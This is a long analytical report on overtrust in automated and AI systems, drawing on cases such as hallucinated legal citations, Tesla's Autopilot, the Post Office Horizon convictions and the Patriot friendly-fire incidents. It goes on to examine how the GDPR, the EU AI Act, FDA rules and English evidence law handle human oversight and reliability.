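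Charlotin's database listed 1,455 cases worldwide on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to an analysis by the legal-data company Vaquill (2026). People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the US cases. Cases involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of 10 October.

These figures count decisions that discuss AI errors, not punishments. Of 587 US entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 record a monetary amount, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of $110,204.38. Canadian courts have also been lenient. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of 250 proceedings ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. By contrast, in November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights barred a Romanian lawyer from representing people before it for two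 years. The Irish Times' *Lawyer barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026) reports that the court said a "cursory" search of its own database would have exposed many of her errors.

The number of cases may have risen because more lawyers are using AI, or because courts and opponents have become better at spotting invented citations. The rise therefore does not show that AI tools have become less accurate or lawyers more careless. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings contained no errors, or contained errors that escaped notice.

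Not all of these lawyers overtrusted AI. In the trademark case, the judge found that the lawyer knew, or consciously avoided learning, that his method would probably produce false citations. *AI Made It Up. The Lawyer Signed His Name* (Goble, 2026) describes a senior Delaware lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee but signed a brief with invented quotations. The firm had an AI policy, had trained more than 200 people and required an experienced lawyer to check AI output. The judge fined the lawyer $2,500 and praised the firm. People who know about the risk can still skip the check, which takes time and usually seems unnecessary.

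Overtrust is a more plausible explanation when the tool was made for lawyers. Some legal research products retrieve documents from a database and generate an answer from them, so a user might assume that every citation is real. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such products. In a 2026 appeal, a lawyer admitted using one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal providers.

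Judges are supposed to catch false citations, but they can also introduce them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision and attributed statements to fictitious people. A law clerk had used generative AI. In October 2026, an appeals court vacated an injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

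### Drivers and a system called Autopilot

Drivers get unusually extensive experience with automation, but much of it is uneventful. In 2016, in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's president at the time tested the system himself. Kahn and colleagues quote his email: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". He had been busy with calls and emails, and said he knew this was not a recommended use.

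Tesla's Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must keep watching the road. The US road-safety regulator examined nearly 1,000 crashes and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles to add more prominent alerts and other controls through a software update. The regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

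In Florida in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. Tesla faced about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

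The two sides disagree about what caused the crash. The victims' side says the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that the car was defective (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames the driver's recklessness. It asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict and was still arguing for this on 9 November 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

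The appeal could change how much a manufacturer pays when drivers rely on its system too much. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The limit would reduce the total from about $243 million to about $172 million. Business groups argue that the verdict could stifle new products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products.

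The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility, but that figure doesn't measure how much Autopilot changed the driver's behaviour. People also reach for their phones in cars without it. A better measure would compare how often the same drivers look away with the system on and off.

### A bank that cut jobs and changed its mind

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia told a union it would cut 90 jobs, 45 of them because an AI "voice bot" was handling customer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones, as Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* reports. The union took the bank to a workplace tribunal.

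The following month, the bank reversed the 45 job cuts and admitted an "error". It told HRD that its first assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*). It let the workers keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

The bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week was weak support for cutting 45 jobs, even if it was right. Forty-five people working 37.5 hours a week work about 1,690 hours in total, so each avoided call would have to save about 50 minutes of staff time to free up that many hours. The bot may also have shortened other calls, which the figure leaves out, but managers could have done this calculation before announcing the cuts.

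The two sides' claims about call volumes could both be true, because calls may have risen for reasons unrelated to the bot, but by 2,000 a week less than they would have without it. The bank could have tested the bot's effect by sending it a random share of callers and comparing how much staff time they and the other callers needed. The number of jobs to cut would still depend on total demand, because new calls could fill the time the bot saved.

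It is hard to tell how much the bank trusted the bot and how much it wanted to save money. HR Leader reports that the union also accused the bank of moving work to India. If that is true, AI may have been only part of the reason for the job cuts. The bank reversed its decision after weeks of union pressure, so it is not clear that it would have found the error, or acted on it, by itself.

### How organisations teach people to defer

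An organisation's rules can affect how readily its staff defer to a system, although the Delaware law firm's rules did not get one senior lawyer to check his brief. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS, which the two services used in different ways. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, can identify threats automatically and can fire without human input while a person supervises.

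Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. But training emphasised drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War gave operators more reason to trust it. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died.

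In some of these incidents, Patriot was not in fully automatic mode, and a person approved firing on a misidentified target. Kahn and colleagues cite a researcher's conclusion that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is in effect fully automatic. Requiring a person to make the final decision gave little protection because the Army had taught operators to react quickly and trust the system.

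The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several qualified sailors help identify an aircraft, and they can do so manually even when AEGIS is in an automatic mode. A 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might malfunction. Yet in 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the plane as civilian and climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported it as a descending military aircraft.

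The comparison makes it plausible that training and default settings affect deference, but it cannot show how much, because the incidents happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats. The Navy's manual also dates from three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it does not show what that crew had learned.

The Vincennes crew may have misread or overlooked AEGIS's information under stress, which is a different error from reading it correctly and rejecting it because they distrusted the system. Scepticism towards equipment also does not always lead to caution. The same manual told crews that they must assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and it gave no correct identification signal.

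### Legal action against exaggerated claims

If false claims lead buyers to trust a product too much, punishing those claims could prevent some bad purchases. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can act against misleading claims about any product. Raji and colleagues explain that the FTC does not have to prove that a seller meant to deceive or that anyone was deceived. A product's design can also be misleading if it suggests an ability the product lacks. The FTC can also act when a product causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits do not outweigh, though this power is more controversial.

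In 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. The FTC also accused Evolv that year of exaggerating how well its AI security scanners detected weapons, and the settlement allowed some schools to cancel their contracts. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 that year for false claims about how they used AI.

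These cases relied on general laws against deception, so regulators do not need an AI law to bring more of them. Whether they bring more depends partly on politics. In December 2025, under a new administration, the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing tool, saying it unduly burdened innovation. That case was about generating fake customer reviews rather than exaggerated claims about a product, so the cancellation does not mean that the agency now tolerates such claims.

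Legal action usually comes after customers have bought the product. It also does little about claims that are true but easy to misapply, such as an accurate test result from a hospital whose patients differ from the buyer's or a high score on a faulty benchmark.

### Would accurate beliefs have changed the decision?

An organisation may know exactly how unreliable a system is and deploy it anyway. Suppose that some software saves a company $1 million a year but has a 10% chance each year of causing $20 million in harm. The expected harm is $2 million, twice the saving. If the company has to pay for only a quarter of the harm, its own expected cost is $500,000, and it gains by using the software. A company that considers only its own finances will deploy a system when

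saving > chance of failure × harm × share of the harm that the company pays for

Overtrust makes a company underestimate the chance of failure, while weak liability reduces the share of the harm it has to pay for. Either can lead it to deploy the software. If this company had to pay for all the harm, it would use the software only if it believed the chance of failure was below 5%, half the true figure. Accurate information would then stop the deployment, but it wouldn't change the decision of a company that pays for only a quarter of the harm.

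One way to distinguish the explanations is to look at what organisations do after they learn that a system works badly. Raji and colleagues mention that New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial-recognition programme after a pilot had a reported error rate of 100%. They also cite an account of Indiana's automated welfare system, under which denials of applications rose by 54%. According to that account, the governor persisted with the system because of a $1.4 billion contract with a group of technology companies. A lack of information alone does not seem to explain either decision.

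The explanations can also combine. A seller with a sales target has a reason to exaggerate, and a buyer who wants to cut costs has a reason not to test the seller's claims closely. The buyer may then sincerely believe a claim they would have doubted if it were less convenient. Stronger liability could make the buyer's beliefs more accurate by giving them a reason to look for problems with the system.

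Collections of failures cannot show how often deployments go wrong. The 283 failures that Raji and colleagues collected would be 28% of 1,000 deployments or about 0.3% of 100,000, and nobody knows how many deployments there were. Journalists are more likely to report a dramatic failure than a system that works, and some failures never become public. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to follow every organisation that adopted a certain kind of system, whether or not the system failed.

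Relying heavily on automation has worked well in some fields. Kahn and colleagues say that it has made air travel much safer, although pilots may lose skills that they need when it fails. They also note that the Army has used Patriot successfully for decades, despite the deaths in 2003. In the Ghanaian teacher-screening experiment, keeping people in charge of the decision made the results worse.

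Hospitals face the same choice again with the second version of the sepsis model. A hospital may lose early warnings for patients who need urgent treatment if it rejects the model because of the first version's bad reputation, or overwhelm its nurses with false alarms if it accepts the model because of its better scores. It could use the same 1,900 or so past admissions to test both the seller's claims and its own doubts.

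## How do assumptions about reliability shape laws and standards?

Laws and standards can build in misplaced trust by presuming that a machine works, by demanding less scrutiny when a person takes part in a decision, or by relying on accuracy figures from the company that sells the system. Courts and regulators keep applying such a rule until somebody amends it, which may take decades, whereas a company that overrates an AI system can change its mind sooner, as the Commonwealth Bank did within a month or so of announcing job cuts.

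### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), which asked for views on changing this rule, sums it up as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it must prove that it worked.

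Until 2000, the law took the opposite position. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could admit a computer's record as evidence only if the side using it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking misuse had made the record inaccurate. That side also had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record.

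In 1997, the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. The barrister Mason explains in *Evidence from computers* that the Commission thought the section served "no useful purpose" and expected courts to fall back on an existing presumption that "mechanical instruments" were in order. Judges had applied that presumption to devices such as speedometers and traffic lights, and the Commission took it to cover computers too.

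Software can fail less visibly than a traffic light, for example by giving one branch of a business a wrong total while every other branch's total is right. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports the view of another barrister, Paul Marshall, that the Commission's reasoning depended on the false beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators' input causes most of them.

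The Post Office introduced Horizon, its branch accounting software, in 1999 and began prosecuting people based on its figures the next year. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office could accuse the branch's sub-postmaster of theft or false accounting without having to prove that Horizon worked. It had also argued for the repeal of section 69. According to Solicitors Journal, the Post Office knew about bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have seen, but did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted.

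The Post Office won more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. In 2019, a group of sub-postmasters proved in the High Court that Horizon had been unreliable, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash the remaining convictions. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the law was meant to overturn around 900 convictions. That number is higher than the Post Office's total, probably because other bodies had also prosecuted people using Horizon's figures.

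Even a very reliable system can provide weak evidence in court. Suppose that accounting software handles monthly accounts for 10,000 branches and gets 99.99% of them right. It will produce 12 false shortfalls a year among its 120,000 accounts. If 24 sub-postmasters a year steal, a third of the shortfalls will be false. A prosecutor could truthfully tell a jury that the software is right 99.99% of the time, but the jury needs to know how often it is right when it shows a shortfall.

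### Would the old rule have prevented the convictions?

The Ministry of Justice blamed the Post Office cases on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It pointed out that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, though it might help defendants question computer evidence. If the Post Office had disclosed what it knew about Horizon's bugs, many defendants could have rebutted the presumption.

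The presumption that computers work correctly made non-disclosure more damaging. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* argues that defendants can usually rebut this presumption only with evidence from inside the computer system, so the burden falls on the people least able to meet it. A sub-postmaster could point to an unexplained shortfall but could not search Horizon's error records. Without the presumption, the Post Office would have had to offer some proof that Horizon worked, and defence lawyers could have questioned that proof.

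Bringing back section 69 might not have been enough, however. Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, also had faults, and the Post Office used its figures to prosecute people in the 1990s, when section 69 was still in force. One of them was Patricia Owen, who was convicted in 1998 and whose family is pursuing an appeal after her death. In a 1993 shoplifting case, *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords had let a store detective who knew the tills confirm that they were working. Someone who uses a machine every day can say that it seemed normal, but it could have seemed normal even with a hidden bug.

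Judges' attitudes also mattered, because rules about admitting evidence will not protect a defendant if the judge cannot imagine the error she describes. In February 2026, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords about June Tooby, a Capture user who represented herself in court and explained why she thought the computer was wrong. He said the judge dismissed her argument without considering it.

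### What ministers have said about reform

The parliamentary record suggests that recent ministers have kept the legal presumption that computers work correctly to avoid delaying prosecutions, although critics often infer that lawmakers believe computers are reliable. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Kidron quotes ministers from two successive governments who said that computer evidence is so common that changing the rule could cause such delays. When the Ministry of Justice asked for views in January 2025, its own minister wrote that Horizon had exposed the presumption's limitations.

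Ministers can therefore keep a rule that treats computers as reliable without believing that they are, much as judges use risk scores that they doubt. If a minister already accepts that software fails but worries about the cost of proving that it works, more evidence of software errors would do little to persuade them, and a cheaper way to test disputed evidence might do more.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to bring back section 69, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, asked for more time. In March, Chakrabarti proposed a different version, which would have abolished the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have dealt with much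 of the worry about delay, because lawyers would not have had to prove that every email or till receipt was reliable.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, which left the presumption in place. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had left a meeting with Levitt expecting her to change the rules of criminal procedure instead. He also cited a letter from her describing stricter requirements abroad, according to Parallel Parliament. France, for example, requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests before courts rely on their output. Arbuthnot argued that these countries' criminal courts still function. Their example counters the most extreme prediction of delay, but only a comparison of costs and waiting times would show how much a stricter rule slows cases.

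Parallel Parliament also records that Kidron called the expected change a "quick fix" in the same debate and asked how defendants would challenge evidence from a system they could not inspect. The problem has not gone away. In May 2026, the Post Office confirmed it would contest three appeals against convictions based on the older Capture software, although its chairman had told MPs in January that legislation should overturn such convictions. He said the Post Office had to follow the rules of the appeal system.

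AI makes both the old rule and the present one harder to apply. Accounting software that shows a false shortfall has malfunctioned, but a face-recognition system can work exactly as designed and still match the wrong person. Asking whether the computer was "operating properly" would not reveal that error. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in law enforcement, told the Ministry of Justice that section 69 and the presumption are both outdated for systems that output probabilities. A court needs to know how often the system is wrong in similar cases.

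The ministry proposes to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts or fraud detection results, and to exclude evidence that a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readouts. The boundary is hard to draw because a breathalyser calculates its result, and many phones use software to combine and sharpen photographs.

### When a person takes part in the decision

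Other laws apply fewer safeguards if a person can correct the machine, though they do not presume that the machine is right. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions apply to decisions that a contract requires, the law authorises or the person explicitly consents to.

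The GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process. Guidance from EU data-protection authorities says that the employee's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and that the employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision. But an employee with full authority may still accept nearly every recommendation the system makes.

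The EU's Court of Justice faced a version of this problem in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan. A bank refused to lend to a woman with a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that lenders made the decisions.

The EU court held that calculating the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to give the applicant the full protection of Article 22, SCHUFA because it only supplied the score and the bank because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The EU court left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

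The judgment is based on what happens in practice, which makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by adding a formal human decision. But it doesn't specify how heavily a lender must rely on a score for the article to apply. High agreement between scores and decisions doesn't prove heavy reliance, because loan officers may have reached the same conclusions independently. A regulator could check this by asking officers to assess a sample of applications before they see the scores.

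The AI Act applies a similar test before anyone uses the system. It imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and credit. Article 6(3) exempts a system in these areas if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A system can qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, checks for departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human judgement, or prepares material for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) first assesses whether the exemption applies and must document that assessment.

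The Act's examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and translating documents. Errors in these tasks can affect the outcome even though a person makes the decision, because that person can only consider what the system has shown them. Suppose a search tool finds 95% of relevant documents, and an official's typical case depends on ten of them. If each miss is independent of the others, at least one document will be missing in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40). The official may read every result carefully and still not know that a relevant document is missing.

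The missing document may not matter if it only repeats another. The exemption also has a good purpose, because strict duties for every translation or filing tool would cost a lot and prevent little harm. But calling a task "preparatory" does not show how much it affects the result. A provider could measure this by giving officials the same cases with and without the tool and counting how many decisions change.

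### How the FDA changed its mind

US law makes a similar distinction for medical software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a clinician's decision is not a medical device, and so is exempt from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information such as patient records, and must provide recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

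In its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA interpreted these criteria narrowly and gave automation bias as a reason. It said that clinicians may be more likely to over-rely on a single answer than on a list of options, and that urgent decisions leave them less time to consider other information. Software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or supported an urgent decision, would therefore generally count as a device. The FDA's examples included software that warns staff about sepsis.

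In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software that gives a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce its device requirements against such software where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. In 2022, the FDA had treated a single recommendation as a risk because of how clinicians might respond to it. It now gives more weight to whether offering other options would make medical sense.

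There is a good argument for the change. Under the 2022 text, a developer could try to avoid regulation by adding alternatives that no competent clinician would choose, which would not make the software safer. But someone has to determine that only one treatment is appropriate. If the software does this and overlooks an allergy, the clinician will see only one option when an alternative is needed. The research on prescribing software showed that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation may not do so, or may not notice the error.

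The three laws differ in what they regulate, but each leaves the first judgement to an organisation that benefits from the lighter treatment.

| Rule | What avoids the stricter requirements | Who judges this first |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A decision in which a person plays a real part | The organisation making the decision |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | A system that does not materially influence decisions | The provider |
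| US rules on clinical software | Software whose recommendations a clinician can independently review | The developer |

### Does adding a person legitimise a flawed tool?

Ben Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such policies can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies on governments' use of algorithms and found three main approaches. Some restrict decisions made solely by algorithms, some require that officials be free to override the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be "meaningful".

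Green first objects that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. Research shows that people struggle to judge an algorithm's accuracy, and that they follow wrong recommendations and override correct ones. Giving officials discretion does not help if they cannot tell when to use it. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight have the same problem. They rarely define the term and often rely on remedies, such as explanations, that may not improve people's judgement.

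His second objection, which follows from the first, is that policymakers may approve an otherwise unacceptable tool because they assume officials will correct its mistakes. Suppose a benefits agency will accept wrongful denials in no more than 5% of cases, and its algorithm wrongly denies 20%. If officials catch 80% of the errors, 4% will remain and the tool will pass. If they catch only 25%, 15% will remain and it will fail. The decision to adopt the tool therefore depends on a catch rate that perhaps nobody has measured. When something goes wrong, the agency can also blame the official who approved the denial, even though managers chose the algorithm.

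Green therefore wants governments to move from human oversight to institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could adopt the tool. The agency would bear the burden of proof, whereas critics now often have to show that a tool already in use is harmful.

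One reply to Green's objection is that people in automated processes do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several other roles, such as explaining a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A benefits official who catches few mistakes may still give a claimant someone to talk to. That is a reason to employ the official, but it doesn't mean the errors have been corrected, so the objection still applies whenever a policy relies on people for accuracy.

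In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, but notes that democracies have long faced the same problem with officials. They limit terms of office, divide powers, require reasons and let courts review decisions so that they don't have to rely on finding perfect rulers. Laux proposes similar principles for overseeing AI, including justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions and transparency. When decisions are collective, a second reviewer could catch some of what the first misses.

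How much a second reviewer helps depends on how independent they are of the first. If each independently catches 40% of errors, together they will catch 64% (1 − 0.6² = 0.64). If both defer to the same convincing output, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. Laux's principles therefore need testing as much as the arrangements Green criticises do, and requiring evidence before adoption, as Green demands, would be one way to test them.

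Institutional review can fail too. Reviewers may accept results without checking them, as the Home Office did with voice recognition, or ignore bad evidence, as New York's transport authority did after its facial-recognition pilot failed. A review protects people only if someone has the power to refuse permission and sometimes uses it. Reviews also take time, so it would make little sense to review every spelling checker as thoroughly as a system that decides on benefits.

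Lawmakers writing human-oversight rules have recognized that people may trust computers too much. When the European Commission explained its 1992 draft of the law that preceded the GDPR, it warned that a computer's result could seem objective and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight. The AI Act also mentions automation bias. Critics can fairly infer that lawmakers expected human involvement to help, but not that they overlooked its weaknesses. Green's objection does not depend on what lawmakers believed, because a rule can fail even if they foresaw the danger.

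### When the provider supplies the accuracy figure

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the systems are and how they measured that accuracy. A system that follows a harmonised standard (a European standard that the EU has cited in its Official Journal) is presumed to meet the Act's requirements that the standard covers. If a standard specified how to measure accuracy but set no minimum, two systems with very different error rates could both follow it.

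Publishing a high accuracy figure might also make people check less. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe an "accuracy paradox" in which efforts to make language models more accurate increase users' blind trust and weaken other checks. They also argue that accuracy figures miss some misleading output, such as answers that contain only true statements but oversimplify a question or make a disputed view look like a consensus. They want regulators to stop treating accuracy as a sufficient remedy, though they do not oppose making models more accurate.

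Their argument is conceptual, but simple arithmetic shows when better accuracy could backfire:

Errors that get through = AI's error rate × share of errors that users miss

| Situation | AI's error rate | Errors users catch | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 10% | 40% | 6% |
| Much better system, users check less | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Slightly better system, users check less | 8% | 10% | 7.2% |
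| Same system with a more impressive figure, users check less | 10% | 10% | 9% |

The much better system is safer even though its users have become careless. Even if they stopped checking altogether, only 2% of answers would be wrong. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 2% could do net harm only if users had previously caught more than 80% of errors, and most people in the chatbot experiments caught far fewer. Cutting it from 10% to 8% could do net harm if users had caught more than 20%.

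The research on prescribing software fits the second row of the table, because greater accuracy increased automation bias but reduced total errors. There is also direct evidence that published figures influence trust. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust depended on both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy they observed. A buyer who has not yet used a system knows only its stated accuracy.

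The danger is greatest when the figure is wrong for the buyer's cases. Test results for the first version of Epic's sepsis model varied widely, so a hospital that relied on the best one could have become less watchful without getting better alerts. But hiding accuracy figures would leave buyers to judge systems by reputation and appearance, which are even less reliable. The table also leaves out a benefit of high figures, which is that they can reduce excessive doubt and stop users from overruling good advice.

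### Rules based on outdated doubts

Lawmakers can also trust machines too little, or keep a rule after the reason for it has weakened. Section 69 sometimes led to arguments about faults that did not matter. In 1997, the House of Lords held that a breath-testing machine's inaccurate clock did not make its alcohol readings inadmissible. The Ministry of Justice warns that if section 69 returned, it could cover text messages, email chains and social media posts. Prosecutors might then have to prove that a phone was working before a victim could show the threats she had received on it.

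Requiring a person to decide can also keep a worse method in use. In the Ghanaian teacher-screening experiment, a law that gave the evaluators the final word would have led to worse choices. Article 22's exceptions allow some automated decisions, but an organisation that is unsure whether an exception applies may add a reviewer to be safe. The UK loosened its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now make a wider range of significant decisions without human involvement, as long as people can contest them and ask for a person to intervene. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

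The Clinical Decision Support Coalition, an industry group, asked the FDA in 2023 to withdraw its 2022 guidance. Its members had a financial interest in lighter regulation, but they could still be right. Delaying a useful warning system can harm patients, just as approving a bad one can. Patients harmed by a delay are harder to identify, because the alert that would have saved them was never issued.

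Laux's periodic mandates could help with both kinds of mistake. If permission to use a system expired after a few years, its operator would have to show that the system still worked, and a regulator that had restricted it would have to show that the restriction was still needed. The FDA revised its guidance after a little over three years, whereas English courts have applied the presumption about computers since 2000.

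## What do human-oversight rules require?

The EU's AI Act lists in unusual detail what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do. Article 14 covers how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 covers the duties of the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system in its work. Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems.

### When the duties start

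Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of either article.

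A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also applies to identical units sold later, as long as the first was sold before the duties start. A company that first sells a credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years without adding oversight features, and the banks that buy it would not have to appoint competent overseers. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. How long other systems stay exempt depends largely on which software updates regulators treat as significant.

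The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, human involvement does not affect whether a system is classed as high-risk, because it does not change what the system is for. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only which systems are high-risk, and the Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the duties for those systems. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already has its own guideline on Article 14.

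### Five things an overseer must be able to do

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. They must also enable the overseer to do five things, as appropriate and proportionate.

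The first requirement is to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A recruiter who uses software to rank job applicants might need to know that the provider tested it mainly on recent graduates. She would also need to notice if it started ranking everyone from one university low. She could easily miss that pattern while reading applications one at a time, so she might need running totals as well as individual scores.

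The second is to remain aware of automation bias, although awareness alone may achieve little. In the research on prescribing software, training people about the bias had little success.

Article 14 does not mention underreliance, so an inspector who checked only how often overseers challenged the system could consider them vigilant even if they reversed more right decisions than wrong ones.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. If the ranking software gives an applicant a score of 70, that might mean that 70% of similar applicants did well in the job, or that this applicant ranks above 70% of the others. A recruiter who confuses the two could reject a good applicant from a strong group. Interpretation tools can help, but they may weaken the second ability. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) lists over-reliance among the side effects of making AI systems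 more explainable and transparent.

The fourth is to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. These actions can require different procedures. The recruiter can disregard a ranking by reading the applications herself, and override it by moving an applicant up the list. Reversing a rejection after the applicant has received the email means reopening the case, which the software can't do alone. She may also be reluctant to use these powers if her manager makes her justify every override but never asks why she accepted a ranking.

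The fifth is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Switching off software that decides which emergency calls get an ambulance first would not be safe if the dispatchers then had no order in which to answer calls. They would need a manual procedure and enough practice to use it.

All five concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply every feature on the list without knowing how many errors get through. Green objects that policymakers approve tools based on human corrections that nobody has measured. That objection still applies unless regulators interpret "effectively" as requiring that measurement.

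### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares the faces of passers-by with a database. The deployer must not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

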